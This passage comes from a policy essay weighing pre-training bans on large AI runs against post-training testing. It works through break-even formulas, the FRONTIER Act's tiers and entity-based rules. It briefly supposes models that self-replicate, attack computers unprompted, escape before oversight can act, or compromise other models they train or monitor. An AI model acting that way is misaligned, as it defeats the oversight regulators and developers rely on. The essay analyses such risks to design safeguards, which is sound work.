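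p[q + (1 − q)m]H > (1 − p)(1 − f)B − K

In the example, p is 9/49, m is 1/9 and f is 1/20. If the test costs nothing, the condition simplifies to

H > 38B / (1 + 8q)

The harm must exceed about 27 times the benefit of a harmless model when q is 0.05, but only 7.6 times when q is 0.5. Even with perfect control, a ban would be better if the harm exceeded 38 times that benefit, because the test still misses one dangerous model in nine.

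Changing the quality of the test moves these break-even points a lot or very little, depending on security:

| Dangerous models the test catches | Break-even harm if q = 0.05 | Break-even harm if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 84B | 8.4B |
| 8 of 9 | 27B | 7.6B |
| 3 of 9 | 6.2B | 5.1B |

A perfect test triples the break-even point when control is good but hardly changes it when control is bad, because no test can prevent harm that happens before the result. Better security also achieves little if the test misses most dangerous models, because the developer then releases them. Money spent on either testing or security is therefore partly wasted if the other is poor.

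Nobody has a good estimate of q, because the accidents of 2026 did far less harm than the catastrophes that proposed bans are meant to prevent, and thefts of weights may go unnoticed. But q is probably higher for a model that attacks computers by itself than for one that does harm only if someone misuses it.

A ban also saves the cost of training, which belongs next to K in the condition unless it has already been subtracted from B. With B at $1 billion, K at $5 million and q at 0.05, the break-even harm is $27 billion if training is free, $22.6 billion if a run costs $125 million and $9.5 billion if it costs $500 million.

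Cheaper training therefore favours waiting and also makes the threshold less accurate. Suppose better methods let four of the nine dangerous projects drop below it while the harmless ones stay above. The break-even harm at q = 0.05 rises from 27B to about 49B (with K at zero again), because fewer of the selected runs are dangerous. Five dangerous runs would now fall outside both a ban and a test that relied on the threshold, so the regulator would have more reason to test small models as well.

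### What the condition leaves out

The condition includes the benefits of harmless models but none from dangerous ones. Dangerous models can also be useful. During Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, defenders used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities. If each dangerous model that the test catches could still bring a benefit of B under restricted access, the break-even point at q = 0.05 would rise from 27B to about 33B.

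The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, would have assessors weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. It defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that the benefits outweigh the risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is sensible in principle, but it requires a forecast of benefits as well as harm, and a company will find it easy to produce a generous forecast of the benefits.

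Rivals may also train a similar model anyway. If a blocked dangerous model has a 50% chance of being matched by an equally dangerous one abroad, the ban prevents only half the expected harm and the break-even point doubles to 54B. But if customers can also use the rivals' harmless models, the ban costs only half as much, which brings the break-even point back to 27B. Rivals weaken the case for a ban most when a country would suffer from their dangerous models but couldn't use their harmless ones.

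Blocking a training run also prevents people from learning from the resulting model. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that can raise the level of a technology over time but never lower it. At the start, nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society. Both building more of it and waiting provide evidence, but building risks permanent harm and waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it takes too many risks because it gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does.

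They prove that the regulator's best policy, judged by its worst case, is an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself on the evidence so far, and revises the cap as new evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm can go as slowly as it likes and pays nothing. Roughly, this works because a firm this eager would hold back only if it saw real value in waiting for news, and then society gains from the caution too. The cap is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

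A speed limit on training runs could cap each new run at three times the compute of the largest one already tested. By the formula from Ho and colleagues, that would allow a gain of about 0.18 with unchanged methods, or four months of progress at the recent rate. Permission for each new run would depend on results from an earlier model, so the limit would apply before training but rest on evidence gathered after a previous run.

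However, the proof assumes a single firm and a regulator that can see the level of the technology and enforce the cap. Competition between countries breaks the single-firm assumption, and the dispute over compute and perplexity shows how hard it is for a regulator to see that level and enforce a cap on it.

A delay also gives safety researchers time to work, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that adding this effect to their model does not change the result. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of that research as unknown and allows it to rise over time, so a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. That could well be true if researchers learn more from studying stronger models. A government with enough political support for only one long pause might then do better to wait, as long as it can still recognise when to pause.

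### Compute selects, tests decide

The last row of the first table resembles a proposal made soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for a two-stage system in which compute determines which models developers must test, and only the test results determine restrictions. It suggests setting the first threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people then expected GPT-5 to use. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattack and self-replication. If the tests found none, the regulator could raise the threshold.

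The article mainly argues that the alternatives are worse. The number of users and a model's "demonstrated impact" are known only after release. Testing every new model would require thousands of tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and the cost would ruin many start-ups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly warns that audits could lead small companies to give up on launching a product.

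Earlier in 2024, Dean Ball had argued against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He noted that American law regulates banks more strictly as their capital grows, which works tolerably because banks generally want to grow. But developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less. Ball also saw no good way to update the threshold. If regulators raise it along with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry.

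Transformer argues that covering only the largest companies is enough because the threshold is meant only to show when a new danger first appears. Transformer explicitly leaves aside what to do once that danger spreads to smaller models. The rule is still useful even though the largest companies already test their models, since a company can stop testing when a competitor is about to launch.

GPT-5 is a harder problem for the proposal because it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. A threshold based on what people expected in 2024 could have missed the model it was meant to catch. Transformer anticipated something like this after OpenAI released o1, and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even for running the model. It also suggested including any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it admitted this was "a bit of a fudge".

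If a rule also includes equally capable models, someone has to assess a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already identified this problem in definitions based on dangerous capabilities. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, still wants CAISI to write a capability-based definition and keep it up to date, because the 10^26 threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws has no strong technical basis. A cheap test of general ability could serve as a first screen, at least for models that outsiders can already use.

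The threshold also depends on companies reporting their compute honestly. According to Transformer, a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to lie to the government about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that none of the EU, the United States and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute. Lying may be less common than legally avoiding the threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to avoid it, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, including reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a trained one.

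### Selecting companies instead of models

Ball later helped develop an alternative. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes applying frontier rules to companies based on their size, whatever models they train. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The sample law doesn't specify what those companies must do, but the requirements could range from publishing information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear plants.

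One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models compares them to banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a failure in one of a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, which is why American law regulates many financial institutions as companies. On this view, a frontier developer is similar because it keeps changing its models, and one compromised model may train or monitor others.

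A company trigger also avoids many arguments about counting, such as whether to include compute lost when a training run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, or whether each round of fine-tuning produces a new model. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on all the models it is training, storing or using. It would also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not the resulting model had a new name.

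A trigger set at $1 billion in research spending would have covered some of the models that compute thresholds miss. OpenAI was already spending far more than that, so it would have covered o4-mini and GPT-5 however little compute they used. The trigger would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a badly guarded training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject triggers based directly on dangerous abilities, at least while people disagree about how to measure them, because such triggers would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities. A company can't avoid a spending trigger by testing less.

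They address two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but bank regulators already use tests of common control to deal with this, and there are few frontier developers to watch. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Governments could restrict the use and possession of powerful models, though this would somewhat reduce personal liberty. They are more confident about investing heavily in defences, probably with the help of frontier models.

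A company trigger determines which companies are overseen, but not when the regulator should act. Its advantage is that the duties apply before, during and after every training run. A regulator could require good security before the company has chosen the size of its next model, then use tests to decide whether the model can be released.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which keeps the duties of the one below:

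| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | A report by each release, and incident reports |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | A licensed outside assessor with access to records at any time |

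The bill counts revenue and spending over 36 months, so a company could meet the large tier's spending condition with $334 million a year, about a third of the Carnegie trigger. But it must also meet the revenue condition. A company that spent $5 billion on models for its own use and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, without an audit. That is a bad gap in a rule meant to cover internal use, and removing the revenue condition would close it.

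The compute trigger has a different weakness. Text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a review of the thresholds every two years but allows officials only to raise them. This protects smaller companies as training grows. But if efficiency improves faster than officials expect, dangerous models could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could lower the threshold.

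In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could therefore pause a training run in progress, but would find it hard to use the power before a run starts, because it requires a finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and there would be no model to examine. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

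### When each stage is the better choice

Blocking a model before training is better when the possible harm is very large compared with the benefit, the developer is likely to lose control of the model before the deployment decision, and testers would probably miss the danger. The case for blocking is stronger if few others could train the same model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reserving compute controls for risks that later penalties can't handle.

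*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports a threshold for pausing runs partly because a regulator can act on it before uncontrollable capabilities emerge. If a dangerous model would certainly escape before anyone could decide what to do with it, q is 1. In the invented example, blocking is then better whenever the harm exceeds 4.2B, and improving the test makes no difference.

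Waiting until after training to oversee a model is better when tests are good, the weights are secure and the developer can withdraw the model quickly. Waiting suits hosted models better than open ones, whose weights must stay secure until the slowest relevant test is finished.

Early rules can also make waiting safer. Suppose a harmless model is worth $1 billion, a dangerous one would do $10 billion of harm, and q is 0.5 because security is poor. Letting the run go ahead and testing the model then loses $240 million on average, so a ban is better. If good security cuts q to 0.05, the same run gains $490 million on average. A rule that allows the run only with that security is therefore better than a ban if the security costs less than $490 million per run. Unlike a ban, the rule also rewards careful developers.

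Some proposals use compute for both purposes, banning training runs above one level and requiring lighter oversight above a lower one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. Two of the four would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring above 10^25. MIRI's proposed treaty has the same structure but would ban runs above 10^24. The fourth would ban all runs above 10^25.

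The hypothetical company's run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be legal, with oversight, under the two proposals with the highest limits and illegal under the others. A ban at 10^27 would restrict developers little today, because the largest run Epoch AI knows of used half that much. It would only stop them from going well beyond the scale anyone has tested, where forecasts are least reliable and a wrong guess about q or H matters most.

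A ban fixed at 10^27 FLOP wouldn't work for long. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, then within a year a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 today, and it would need only a licence or monitoring. The regulator would have to lower the threshold as methods improved, or be confident by then that tests and security could handle such a model.
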